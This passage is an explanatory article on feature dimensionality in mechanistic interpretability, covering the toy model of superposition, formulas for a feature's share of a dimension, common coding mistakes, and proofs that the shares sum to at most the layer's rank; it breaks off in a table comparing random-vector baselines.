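# Feature dimensionality: measuring what fraction of a dimension a feature gets in a neural network

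## Background: features as directions, and a toy model in which they are known

Feature dimensionality measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of one dimension of a neural network layer a single feature of the input occupies. A feature with a dimension to itself gets 1, a feature the layer doesn't represent gets 0, and features that share dimensions get something in between. Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, introduced the measure in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Adam Scherlis and colleagues studied the same quantity that year under the name capacity. Both groups work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain trained networks by breaking them into parts a person can understand.

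### Features as directions

A layer of a neural network turns each input into a list of m numbers, one for each neuron in the layer. This list is called the hidden vector h, and it lies in a space of m dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network may represent, for example that a picture contains a floppy ear or that a text is in French.

Elhage and colleagues are not confident in any definition of a feature. Counting every function of the input would include mixtures such as "cat plus car", while counting only properties that humans understand would exclude anything a protein-folding model has learned that biologists have not. Their tentative working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The lack of a firm definition matters a good deal for trained networks, but not for their toy model, where a feature is one coordinate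 of the input.

The idea that features correspond to directions comes partly from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words inside language models. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction of their own. In general form, each feature i has a feature vector W_i, and the hidden vector is a weighted sum:

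h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + … + x_n W_n

Here n is the number of features and x_i is the value of feature i on the current input, which is zero when the feature is absent. The direction of W_i distinguishes feature i from the others, and its length sets how strongly the feature enters the hidden vector. This representation suits neural networks because a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out feature i in one step if its weights point along W_i.

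For trained networks, the weighted sum is an approximation and a hypothesis. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) state it formally as the linear representation hypothesis in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite evidence of exceptions in language models, where some representations run along curves or take up several dimensions, so no single direction can describe them.

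### Overlap, interference and sparsity

A space of m dimensions can hold only m mutually orthogonal vectors, but a network may have use for many more features than that. For example, large language models have information about people who are only modestly famous, and Elhage and colleagues presume that there are more such people than neurons. If the vectors need only be nearly orthogonal, the number that fit grows exponentially with m for a fixed tolerance. Superposition uses these nearly orthogonal directions to represent more features than the layer has dimensions. Some of the feature vectors must then overlap, meaning that their dot product W_i · W_j is not zero.

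Overlap has a cost when something later in the network reads a feature back. The most direct way to read feature i is to project the hidden vector onto W_i. The result splits into two parts:

W_i · h = ||W_i||² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j

The first part is the signal, and the second is interference, the false signal that other active features produce because their vectors overlap with W_i. Suppose W_1 = (1, 0) and W_2 = (0.6, 0.8). An input that contains only the second feature, at strength 1, gives a reading of 0.6 for the first feature.

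How much this matters depends on how often features are active. Sparsity, S, is the probability that a feature is zero on a given input, and the activation probability is p = 1 − S. Many natural features seem to be very sparse. For example, most positions in an image contain no dog's head, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. Two independent features with p = 0.05 are active together on one input in 400.

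Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case in which this makes sharing worthwhile. Two independent features, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension with W_1 = 1 and W_2 = −1, so that h = x_1 − x_2. A decoder (any procedure that recovers feature values from the hidden vector) takes a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. It is right when neither feature is active and when only one is. When both are active they cancel, h is 0, and the decoder misses both. That happens with probability p², and since two features are then wrong, the expected squared error is 2p². The alternative is to store the first feature alone and always guess 0 for the second, at an expected error of p. With p = 0.05, sharing costs 0.005 and the dedicated dimension costs 0.05. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half. (Guessing the second feature's average value instead of 0 is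 a fairer comparison, and it moves the break-even point down to one third.)

The example depends on a decoder that treats positive and negative values differently. Sparsity makes it rare for two features to be active at once, but a single active feature still produces false readings on every feature whose vector overlaps with its own. In the example, the decoder removes these false readings based on their sign.

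Prieto and colleagues define a set of features as being in superposition if each feature overlaps with at least one other and a single decoder can recover every feature's value to within a stated tolerance. They require recovery because overlapping vectors that no decoder could disentangle would be of little use to a network. The 2026 survey adopts the same definition. This definition is stricter than checking whether features outnumber dimensions, because the features must be recoverable, but it is also looser, because a set with no more features than dimensions can meet it.

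### The toy model

We don't have a list of the true features in a trained network, so we can't check claims about how they share dimensions. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by generating the features themselves and training a small network to compress them into a narrow layer and then reconstruct them.

The input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is a feature. Feature i is zero with probability S and otherwise is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the other features. Each feature also has an importance I_i, which sets how much errors on that feature count. Importance represents the fact that some properties of the input help a network with its task far more than others.

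The network first compresses the input:

h = Wx

W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n. Multiplying W by x adds up the columns of W, each scaled by its feature's value, which is the weighted sum given earlier. If feature i is the only active feature and has value 1, then h equals column i. Column i is therefore the feature vector W_i, so we can read it directly from the trained weights instead of estimating it, as we would have to for a language model.

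The network then tries to restore the input:

x' = ReLU(W^T h + b) = ReLU(W^T W x + b)

Entry i of W^T h is the dot product W_i · h, so the toy model reads each feature along the same vector used to write it. Elhage and colleagues chose this tied readout partly because it makes clear which direction belongs to which feature. The bias b adds a constant to each reading. If the network has dropped a feature, the bias can supply that feature's average value as an estimate. For the other features, a negative bias can cancel small amounts of interference. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces every negative number with zero.

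Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error, weighted by importance and summed over inputs and features:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

Most of the model's behaviour follows from the ReLU. Without it the network is linear, and by adapting an equation from earlier work on linear networks Elhage and colleagues show that the loss behaves like

Σ_i I_i (1 − ||W_i||²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i · W_j)²

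The first sum shrinks as feature vectors approach length 1, so representing more features reduces it. The second sum grows with every overlap. In a linear network, the increase in the second sum always outweighs the gain from an extra feature, so the best solution gives the m most important features orthogonal vectors and drops the others, however sparse the data are. With a ReLU, negative dot products add nothing to the second sum when only one feature is active, because the ReLU sets the negative readings they cause in other features to zero, which is the correct value. They still increase the loss when both features are active, but in very sparse data most inputs with any active features have only one, so single-feature inputs dominate the loss.

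The experiments confirm this with n = 20 features, m = 5 dimensions and importance falling by 30% from each feature to the next. On dense data (S = 0), the ReLU network behaves like the linear one and keeps five features. As sparsity rises, it represents more features by letting their vectors overlap, and the less important features overlap first. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved in essentially the same way.

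### Five features in two dimensions

The changes are easiest to follow with m = 2, where the feature vectors can be drawn as arrows on a page. Elhage and colleagues trained the model on five features of differing importance at three levels of sparsity.

On dense data, the two most important features get orthogonal vectors and the other three get vectors of length zero. All five features are active on almost every input, so any overlap between their vectors would constantly cause errors.

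At 80% sparsity, the four most important features form two antipodal pairs, in which the two vectors point in exactly opposite directions. The fifth feature is still not represented. The two pairs are at right angles, so they do not interfere with each other. Within a pair, the dot product is −1 if the vectors have length 1. When one feature is active at 0.8 and its partner is inactive, the partner's reading is −0.8 and the ReLU sets it to zero. If the partner is also active, at 0.3, the readings are 0.5 and −0.5, and the network gets both features wrong. At this sparsity, both features in a given pair are active in 4% of inputs.

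At 90% sparsity, the model represents all five features, and their vectors form a pentagon. Neighbouring vectors are 72° apart and have a dot product of about 0.31 at length 1, while vectors two places apart have a dot product of about −0.81. An active feature therefore causes positive interference on its two neighbours, which the ReLU lets through, and negative interference on the other two features, which the ReLU removes. A negative bias can cut off the positive interference, but it also lowers the active feature's own output. Elhage and colleagues found that the vectors in their pentagon solutions were slightly longer, which compensates for this. The arrangement works because features are now less often active together. Two or more of the five are active on about 8% of inputs at 90% sparsity, compared with about 26% at 80%.

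These basic results are solid for the toy model. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each independently reproduced parts of the work, and the two at OpenAI reproduced the plots of feature dimensionality. It is less clear whether the results carry over to large networks. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to generalise but were much less sure about the neat geometry.

One reason for caution is that the toy model assumes features are independent. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on data recording which of 10,000 common words occur in each stretch of Wikipedia text, where some words tend to occur together. They found that interference could help. The vectors for "December" and "Christmas" pointed in similar directions, so the presence of "December" raised the reading for "Christmas", often correctly. This pattern was most prominent when the hidden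 layer was very narrow or when training penalised large weights. The overlap between two vectors can be calculated from the weights alone, but how much damage it does depends on which features tend to occur together.

### Shared dimensions and rotated neurons

Trained networks often contain neurons that respond to several unrelated properties, which interpretability researchers call polysemantic. Superposition produces them because a layer that represents more features than it has neurons must have at least one neuron that responds to more than one feature. But a layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition.

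Suppose a model has two features and two neurons, with W_1 = (1, 0) and W_2 = (0, 1), so each neuron responds to one feature. If we rotate both vectors by 45°, to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), both neurons respond to both features, and someone inspecting one neuron at a time would see a mixture. But the dot product of the two vectors is still zero, so projecting onto W_1 returns the first feature without any of the second. Shi and colleagues use this case to explain why their definition uses feature vectors rather than neurons, since every neuron can help represent every input while each feature still has a whole dimension to itself.

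The neuron axes have no special role in the toy model, because the output depends on W only through W^T W, and applying the same rotation to every column of W leaves that product unchanged. A measure of how features share dimensions should likewise depend only on the lengths of the feature vectors and the dot products between them.

Dividing the number of dimensions by the number of features meets that requirement but gives only an average. Two antipodal pairs fit four features into two dimensions, so each gets half a dimension, and the pentagon gives each of its five features two fifths. The average stops being informative when features get different fractions. If three dimensions hold one feature on its own axis and four more in antipodal pairs, the average is three fifths of a dimension, which describes none of the five. Elhage and colleagues therefore measured the fraction of a dimension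 that a specific feature gets, using a ratio built from the length of that feature's vector and its overlaps with all the other features' vectors.

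## Calculating one feature's share

Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

D_i = ||W_i||² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i divided by its length, which gives a unit vector in the same direction. The sum runs over all n features, including feature i itself.

The numerator is the squared length of the feature vector, which indicates how strongly the network represents the feature. The denominator measures how many features share that feature's direction. Each dot product Ŵ_i · W_j is how far vector j extends along feature i's direction, and squaring it stops positive and negative values from cancelling. If all the vectors have length 1, a vector on the same line adds 1 to the denominator, a vector at right angles adds 0, and any other vector adds an amount between 0 and 1. D_i is the fraction of the total squared length along feature i's direction that comes from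 feature i.

In the earlier example, W_1 = (1, 0) and W_2 = (0.6, 0.8) extend by 1 and 0.6 along the direction of W_1, so D_1 = 1/(1 + 0.36), or about 0.74. D_2 has the same value because both vectors have length 1.

D_i is at most 1 because the j = i term in the denominator equals the numerator, and the other terms are squares, so they can't be negative. D_i is greater than 0 whenever W_i is nonzero.

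Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, write their capacity without a unit vector:

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

Both formulas give the same number. If we multiply the top and bottom of the first by ||W_i||², the numerator becomes ||W_i||⁴, which is (W_i · W_i)². In the denominator, each unit vector Ŵ_i becomes W_i.

A third version shows what the share depends on. Writing θ_ij for the angle between vectors i and j, and turning the ratio upside down, gives

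1/D_i = 1 + Σ_{j≠i} cos²θ_ij × (||W_j|| / ||W_i||)²

Each other feature j lowers feature i's share by an amount that depends on the angle between their vectors and on the length of j's vector relative to i's.

### Three cases by hand

If feature i is orthogonal to every other feature, its dot products with their vectors are all zero. The denominator is then just ||W_i||², so D_i = 1, which means the feature has a dimension to itself.

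In an antipodal pair with W_1 = (1, 0) and W_2 = (−1, 0), the dot products of Ŵ_1 with the two vectors are 1 and −1. Their squares add up to 2, so D_1 = 1/2. The same calculation gives D_2 = 1/2.

If two features lie on one axis but have different lengths, such as W_1 = (1, 0) and W_2 = (0.5, 0), their squared lengths add up to 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The first feature contributes 1 of this and the second 0.25, so D_1 = 1/1.25 = 0.8 and D_2 = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2.

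The angle is the same for both features, so the unequal split must come from their relative length. Features on a single axis divide it in proportion to their squared lengths. If one of two vectors is a tenth as long as the other, it gets about 1% of the axis.

### All features at once

The matrix M = W^T W, called the Gram matrix, holds every dot product that the calculation needs. Entry M_ij is W_i · W_j, and the diagonal entry M_ii is ||W_i||². To find the shares of all n features:

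1. Compute M = W^T W.
2. Square every entry of M and add up each row.
3. Square each diagonal entry of M and divide it by the total for its row.

Because M is symmetric, the row totals are the diagonal entries of the matrix product M × M. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, accordingly write the measure as

D_i = (M_ii)² / (M²)_ii

In the numerator of this formula we square a single number, while in the denominator we multiply the whole matrix by itself and then take a diagonal entry. In the programming libraries NumPy and PyTorch, M**2 squares each entry separately, so each diagonal entry of M**2 equals the numerator for that feature. Code that uses these entries as the denominators gives every feature a share of 1.

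For an example with three features in two dimensions, add W_3 = (0, −0.5) to the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The Gram matrix is

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.25 |

The squared entries in the three rows add up to 1.36, 1.52 and 0.2225, and the squared diagonal entries are 1, 1 and 0.0625. Dividing each squared diagonal entry by its row's sum gives shares of about 0.74, 0.66 and 0.28. Adding the third feature left D_1 unchanged, because W_3 is orthogonal to W_1, but lowered D_2 from 0.74 to 0.66. The shares add up to about 1.67, which is below the limit of 2 for two dimensions.

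The Gram form is signal divided by signal plus noise, because the denominator includes the feature's own term. Ivanov and colleagues describe it as a signal-to-noise ratio, but that ratio is D_i/(1 − D_i). When D_i is one half, the squared overlaps with all the other features add up to the feature's own term.

The Gram matrix gets large when there are many features. Ivanov and colleagues also give a version that uses the frame operator F = W W^T, which has only m rows and m columns:

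D_i = ||W_i||⁴ / (W_i^T F W_i)

Dividing W_i^T F W_i by ||W_i||² gives the total squared length along feature i's direction, which is the denominator in the original formula. The two versions give the same shares, but with 10,000 features in two dimensions, M has 100 million entries and F has four.

Fourth powers can also cause rounding errors. A vector length of 0.01 has a fourth power of 10⁻⁸, which the 16-bit format float16 rounds to zero. Converting the weights to 32-bit or 64-bit numbers first is safer.

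### Many short vectors in the denominator

Many short vectors can together reduce the shares of features with longer vectors. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the toy model on datasets of limited size, with 10,000 features, two hidden dimensions and a sparsity of 0.999. On large datasets, five of the features formed a pentagon and the rest had short vectors. A pentagon on its own gives each feature a share of 2/5, but the measured shares were noticeably lower. Henighan and colleagues attribute this to the other 9,995 features, whose small contributions add up in the denominator.

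A rough calculation with invented lengths shows that this explanation is plausible. Suppose the pentagon vectors have length 1 and the other vectors have length 0.01 and point in random directions. In two dimensions, a random vector has on average half of its squared length along any given direction, so each short vector adds about 0.00005 to the denominator for a pentagon feature. Together the 9,995 short vectors add about 0.5. This raises the denominator from 2.5 to 3 and lowers each pentagon feature's share from 0.4 to about 0.33. Each short vector gets a share of only about 0.00003, but together they take up about a third of a dimension. Leaving features with negligible shares out of the calculation can therefore noticeably raise the shares of those that remain.

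The formula also works for vectors that don't represent features. Henighan and colleagues applied it to training examples by replacing W_i with the model's hidden vector for the i-th example. In models trained on small datasets, the hidden vectors of the T training examples formed a regular polygon, and each example had a dimensionality of about 2/T. Individual features had small dimensionalities in the same models. Henighan and colleagues concluded that these models were memorising whole examples instead of learning the features.

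### What leaves the shares unchanged

Rotating all the feature vectors together changes none of the shares, because it leaves the Gram matrix unchanged.

Multiplying every vector by the same nonzero number c also has no effect, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the capacity formula by c⁴. For example, two vectors on one axis with lengths 2 and 1 give the same shares, 0.8 and 0.2, as vectors with lengths 1 and 0.5. Rescaling only one vector changes its feature's share and the shares of the features it overlaps with, unless the vector is orthogonal to all the others.

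Reversing the sign of any one vector leaves the shares unchanged too, because the formula squares every dot product. Two identical vectors therefore get one half each, like an antipodal pair, although the toy model can distinguish the two features only in the antipodal case.

The shares change if we stretch the hidden space more in some directions than in others. For example, if two features have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), a linear map can leave the first where it is and send the second to (0, 1). This raises each feature's share from 0.74 to 1.

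If networks write and read features with separate weights, two networks with identical outputs can give the same feature different shares. As Elhage and colleagues point out for word embeddings, we can apply an invertible linear map to the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that follow without changing the model's behavior. We can't make this change freely in the toy model, because it uses the same vector to write and read each feature.

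### A feature with a zero vector

If a network drops a feature completely, W_i is the zero vector and the formula gives 0/0. The unit vector is also undefined, because a zero vector has no direction. Scherlis and colleagues set the capacity to 0 in this case, which matches what Elhage and colleagues say, that features the model hasn't learned have a dimensionality of 0.

The choice has a mathematical justification, which Scherlis and colleagues give as a limit "from almost all directions". Let W_i be a short vector of length ε pointing along a unit vector u. Its share is

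D_i = ε² / (ε² + Σ_{j≠i} (u · W_j)²)

As ε shrinks, the numerator goes to zero while the sum in the denominator stays fixed, so the share goes to zero. The exception is when u is orthogonal to every other feature vector. The sum is then zero, and the share is 1 for every positive ε. Such a direction exists only if the other feature vectors do not span the hidden space.

In code, it is best to explicitly assign zero vectors a dimensionality of 0, since dividing zero by zero returns "not a number". Ivanov and colleagues note that randomly initialised vectors have nonzero length with probability 1, so the case doesn't arise at the start of training. If the model effectively drops a feature during training, that feature's vector may also end up very short rather than exactly zero, and the ordinary formula then applies.

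### A normalisation mistake

The two standard formulas are easy to mix up. The version with ||W_i||² in the numerator needs the unit vector in the denominator, and the version without the unit vector needs ||W_i||⁴ in the numerator. Combining the numerator of the first with the denominator of the second gives

||W_i||² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

which is D_i divided by ||W_i||². For vectors of length 1 this makes no difference, so the faulty ratio passes any test that uses only unit vectors. It gives the right answer for orthogonal features, antipodal pairs and regular pentagons of unit length. The mistake shows up as soon as the lengths vary:

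| Feature vectors | Correct shares | Faulty ratio |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (1, 0) and (0.5, 0) | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
| (0.5, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) and (e, e), with e = 10⁻⁶ | about 1, 1 and 2 × 10⁻¹² | about 1, 1 and 1 |

The last row is the most misleading. The third feature has almost no length and lies between two features of length 1, so it should get almost nothing. Its squared length is 2e², and its squared overlaps with the first two features are e² each. The faulty ratio divides 2e² by a sum only slightly larger than 2e², which gives nearly 1. The correct formula gives a value near 0, so the error is in the code, but someone who sees the faulty value could easily conclude that feature dimensionality can't distinguish a dropped feature from one with a dedicated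 dimension.

Replacing every vector with its unit vector is also a mistake. Two features with lengths 1 and 0.5 on the same axis would then each get a share of one half, and so would the third feature in the last row.

Multiplying W by 2 and recalculating reveals the first mistake, because the correct shares stay the same while the faulty ratios fall to a quarter of their previous values. It doesn't reveal the second mistake, because the unit vectors don't change. The pair with lengths 1 and 0.5 reveals both mistakes, because only the correct formula gives 0.8 and 0.2.

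### Reporting lengths beside the shares

Feature dimensionality can be high even when a feature's vector is very short, but only if the vector has a direction to itself. Take the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 10⁻⁶). The third vector is orthogonal to the other two, so D_3 is exactly 1, the highest possible value and the same as for the two features with vectors a million times longer. But the toy model would output the third feature at 10⁻¹² of its true value, because the tied readout multiplies each feature by the squared length of its vector, so the model has effectively dropped the feature.

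A feature's share exceeds one half whenever its vector's squared length is greater than the sum of the other vectors' squared projections onto its direction, so the vector doesn't have to be exactly orthogonal to the others. Even a very short vector can meet this condition if the other vectors have very small components in its direction.

Scherlis and colleagues likewise point out that a feature with a capacity of 1 keeps that capacity if its vector changes to any other nonzero length. More generally, they note that a set of capacities doesn't determine the weight matrix. In the small network they analysed, whose neurons square their inputs, the expected loss depends on both the capacity and the squared length of each feature, so it can't be calculated from the capacities alone.

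For these reasons, reports of D_i should also give ||W_i||. In the toy model, the lengths can be compared with 1, because a feature with a dedicated dimension and a vector of length 1 is read back at its true value. A network with separate reading weights has no such fixed standard, so the lengths are useful mainly for comparing features with one another.

The two numbers together also let a reader recover the feature's total squared overlap with all the others:

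Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j)² = ||W_i||⁴ × (1/D_i − 1)

For the feature with length 0.5 and a share of 0.2, this gives 0.0625 × 4 = 0.25, the square of its dot product with the longer vector on the same axis.

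## Adding up the shares and comparing the sum with the number of dimensions

If D_i is the fraction of a dimension that feature i gets, the fractions for all the features together should not exceed the number of dimensions in the layer. They never do, because for every matrix W

Σ_i D_i ≤ rank(W) ≤ m

The rank of W is the number of dimensions that the feature vectors span. It is usually m when features outnumber dimensions, but it can be smaller. If all the feature vectors in a ten-dimensional layer lie in one plane, the rank is 2 and the shares add up to at most 2.

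Scherlis and colleagues proved this limit in 2022. They also give a lower limit of 1, which applies if at least one vector is nonzero. The sum equals 1 when all the vectors lie on one line, because they then share a single dimension.

The upper limit helps catch mistakes. For example, the normalisation mistake described earlier gives the vectors (0.5, 0) and (0, 1) a total of 5 in two dimensions, so the formula must be wrong. A total within the limit is not evidence that the vectors represent real features, because any list of vectors satisfies the theorem.

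### Why the sum can't exceed the rank

The proof by Ivanov and colleagues compares D_i with a second measure of a feature's share, called its leverage score. No feature's D_i is larger than its leverage score, and the leverage scores add up to the rank, so the D_i can't add up to more than the rank.

The proof is easiest to follow in a particular set of coordinates. The frame operator F = WW^T is a symmetric matrix, so the hidden space has m perpendicular axes along which F only stretches or shrinks vectors. These axes are the eigenvectors of F, and the factor for axis k is the eigenvalue λ_k. If c_ik is the component of W_i along axis k, then

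λ_k = Σ_i c_ik²

λ_k is the total squared length of all the feature vectors along axis k. If λ_k is zero, no feature vector has any component along that axis, so we can ignore the axis. The number of axes left is the rank of W.

In these coordinates, ||W_i||² is the sum of the c_ik² over k, and W_i^T F W_i is the same sum with each term multiplied by λ_k. The share is therefore

D_i = (Σ_k c_ik²)² / Σ_k λ_k c_ik²

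The leverage score is

ℓ_i = W_i^T F⁺ W_i = Σ_k c_ik² / λ_k

Here F⁺ is the pseudoinverse of F, which divides by λ_k along each axis where λ_k is positive and gives zero along the rest. Each term c_ik²/λ_k is the fraction of the total squared length along axis k that comes from feature i. The leverage score is the sum of these fractions over all the axes, while D_i is a single fraction measured along the feature's own direction.

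The comparison between the two uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For any two lists of numbers a_k and b_k,

(Σ_k a_k b_k)² ≤ (Σ_k a_k²) (Σ_k b_k²)

We choose a_k = c_ik √λ_k and b_k = c_ik / √λ_k. The square roots cancel in each product a_k b_k, which leaves c_ik², so the inequality becomes

(Σ_k c_ik²)² ≤ (Σ_k λ_k c_ik²) (Σ_k c_ik² / λ_k)

Dividing both sides by the first factor on the right gives D_i ≤ ℓ_i.

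On each axis, the features' fractions add up to 1. The number of axes equals the rank of W, so the leverage scores of all the features add up to that rank, which completes the proof.

Scherlis and colleagues had worked with the Gram matrix instead. If we scale row i of W^T W to length 1, then D_i is the square of that row's i-th entry. All n rows lie in a subspace whose dimension is the rank of W. The i-th entry of any unit vector in this subspace is at most the length of the i-th standard basis vector's projection onto it. The squares of these projected lengths add up to the rank of W. These squares are the leverage scores, so both proofs depend on the same quantity.

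The newer proof also gives the exact size of any shortfall:

rank(W) − Σ_i D_i = Σ_i (ℓ_i − D_i)

If W has rank m, the layer has no unused dimensions, even if the shares add up to less than m. Any shortfall comes entirely from features whose share is below their leverage score.

### When the sum reaches the limit

The sum equals the rank only if D_i = ℓ_i for every feature. The two sides of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality are equal only when the a_k are proportional to the b_k, which here means λ_k has the same value on every axis along which W_i has a component.

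If this holds for every feature, we can group the features by their value of λ. Features with different values have no axis in common, so their vectors are orthogonal. Each group therefore occupies its own subspace, orthogonal to every feature outside the group, and is called an orthogonal block. Within that subspace, the squared lengths of the vectors' projections onto any direction add up to λ, so the group is a tight frame.

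The formula for the share becomes much simpler in this case:

D_i = ||W_i||² / λ

Within a block, each feature's share is proportional to the squared length of its vector, and the shares add up to the number of dimensions the block occupies.

The vectors (2/3, 1/3), (2/3, −2/3) and (1/3, 2/3) are an example with unequal lengths. The squares of their first components add up to 1, and so do the squares of their second components. The products of each vector's two components are 2/9, −4/9 and 2/9, which add up to 0. F is therefore the identity matrix and λ is 1. The shares equal the squared lengths, which are 5/9, 8/9 and 5/9, and they add up to 2, the number of dimensions.

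Scherlis and colleagues prove that a single tight frame in m dimensions can produce any list of shares between 0 and 1 that adds up to m. The main step in their construction divides one feature's share between two features. If one feature has a vector v and another has the zero vector, we can replace these with v cos θ and −v sin θ. The total squared length in every direction stays the same, so F doesn't change, and the two features now have cos²θ and sin²θ of the original share.

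A sum of m is not evidence of superposition, because the sum is m both when a network gives m features their own dimensions and drops all the others, and when it gives each of n features an equal share of m/n. To tell these cases apart, we have to look at the individual shares.

If the shares add up to the number of dimensions, we still don't know how large the blocks are. Scherlis and colleagues compare one large block with many small ones. In one large block, features can divide the dimensions in any proportions, but their shares determine the relative lengths of their vectors. With many small blocks, the shares in each block must add up to a whole number, but we can lengthen or shorten all the vectors in a block by the same factor without changing any shares. Block size matters for interpretability because small blocks let us choose axes for the hidden space that each mix only a few features,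 whereas a large block makes each axis mix many.

Grouping features by their eigenvalue λ, as Ivanov and colleagues do, doesn't always find the smallest blocks. For example, two antipodal pairs at right angles are separate blocks, but if all four vectors have length 1, both pairs have λ = 2, so the method puts all four into one tight frame. If we double the lengths in one pair, its eigenvalue becomes 8 and the method separates the pairs, although every feature's share is still one half.

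### Comparing D_i with the leverage score

Suppose a plane contains just two feature vectors, each of length 1, at an angle of 60°. Their dot product is 0.5, so each feature has a share of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The shares add up to 1.6, even though the vectors span both dimensions.

We calculate the leverage scores using the axes of F, one midway between the two vectors and the other perpendicular to it. Each vector is 30° from the first axis, so it has 0.75 of its squared length along that axis and 0.25 along the other. Adding the two vectors' squared lengths along each axis gives eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5. Each feature supplies half of the total on each axis, so its leverage score is 0.75/1.5 + 0.25/0.5 = 1, or one whole dimension.

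The shortfall of 0.4 arises because the vectors cover the plane unevenly, with three times as much squared length along one axis as along the other. Changing the angle shows how differently the two measures behave:

| Angle between the vectors | D_i of each feature | Sum of the D_i | Leverage score of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.57 | 1.14 | 1 |
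| 1° | 0.5001 | 1.0002 | 1 |
| 0° | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

D_i falls smoothly as the vectors come together. The leverage score stays at 1 until they coincide, then drops to one half because the rank falls from 2 to 1.

Scherlis and colleagues proposed the leverage score, though not under that name, as an alternative definition of capacity, and noted that it is "somewhat more discontinuous" in W than the original. The original definition can also jump when a vector shrinks to zero, but the leverage score is more sensitive to tiny changes. With only the two vectors (1, 0) and (0.01, 0.01), the second feature has a D_i of about 0.0004 but a leverage score of 1, because no other vector has a component in the second dimension. Adding a third vector, (0, 1), lowers that leverage score to about 0.0002.

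The leverage score has these jumps, but it doesn't change when we apply an invertible linear map to the hidden space. Scherlis and colleagues describe it as the value D_i would have if we first stretched the space until the feature vectors covered every direction equally. For instance, stretching the space to make (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) perpendicular raises each vector's share from 0.74 to 1, but their leverage scores are 1 before and after. This is an advantage in a network where later weights can undo the stretching. Scherlis and colleagues leave open which definition will be more useful in realistic models.

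Leverage scores, though, are of little use for comparing a total with the number of dimensions. They always add up to the rank, so their total shows only whether the feature vectors span the whole layer. The sum of the D_i also depends on how evenly the vectors cover the layer.

### The sum in 3,200 trained toy models

Ivanov and colleagues measured the sum in 3,200 toy models with the same ReLU network and loss that Elhage and colleagues used. Each model had 1,024 features of equal importance and equal sparsity. They trained two models with different random seeds for each combination of 32 hidden dimension counts, from 16 to 512, and 50 sparsity values, from 0 to 0.99.

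In all of these runs, the shares added up to approximately m. At high sparsity the sum fell slightly below m even though W kept its full rank, so uneven coverage must account for the gap. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that interference is stronger on dense data and forces the features into tighter arrangements. At high sparsity, they found that some feature vectors spread over axes with different eigenvalues.

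The finding that the shares add up to about m, the number of dimensions, is called capacity saturation, and it is the basis for a theory of the toy model. If the sum is exactly m, every feature vector must lie within a single eigenspace of F (the set of directions that share one eigenvalue), and the features must form tight frames. But the networks' sums only came close to m, which is a much weaker condition than equality.

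How much weaker depends on how uneven the coverage can be before the sum drops noticeably. Let λ_max and λ_min be the largest and smallest eigenvalues on the axes that a feature vector uses. Ivanov and colleagues prove that

D_i / ℓ_i ≥ 1 − ((λ_max − λ_min) / (λ_max + λ_min))²

If the best-covered axis has twice the squared length of the worst-covered one, the fraction in brackets is one third, so D_i is at least 8/9 of the leverage score. If this is true of every feature, the sum is at least 89% of the rank, which is its maximum, even though coverage varies by a factor of two across the hidden space.

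Ivanov and colleagues also limit how much of the total leverage can belong to features that depart from the exact result. If the sum is 99% of the rank, features whose D_i is at least 10% below their leverage score can account for at most 10% of the total leverage. There could still be many of these features if their vectors are short, since short vectors usually have small leverage scores.

### What random vectors would give

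Ivanov and colleagues plot the sums but don't give figures for the shortfalls or compare the sums with those for vectors pointing in random directions. We need that comparison to judge whether a sum close to m is surprising, and we can approximate it well in a few lines.

Suppose n vectors of length 1 point in independent random directions in m dimensions. We can choose coordinates so that W_i lies along the first axis. The dot product of W_i with another vector W_j is then the first component of W_j. The squares of the m components of W_j add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/m. The other n − 1 vectors therefore add about (n − 1)/m to the denominator of D_i, which gives

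D_i ≈ 1 / (1 + (n − 1)/m) = m / (m + n − 1)

The sum of all n shares is about n/(m + n − 1) of its limit, m. The approximation is good for 1,024 vectors because the total of 1,023 random squares typically differs from its average by only about 4%. Drawing the weights from a normal distribution, a common way to initialise a network, gives almost the same result, although the vectors then differ slightly in length.

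For the widths in the sweep, random vectors would give the following values if all 1,024 features were represented:

| Hidden dimensions m | Share of each random vector | Equal share at the limit, m/n | Sum as a fraction of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0154 | 0.0156 | 99% |
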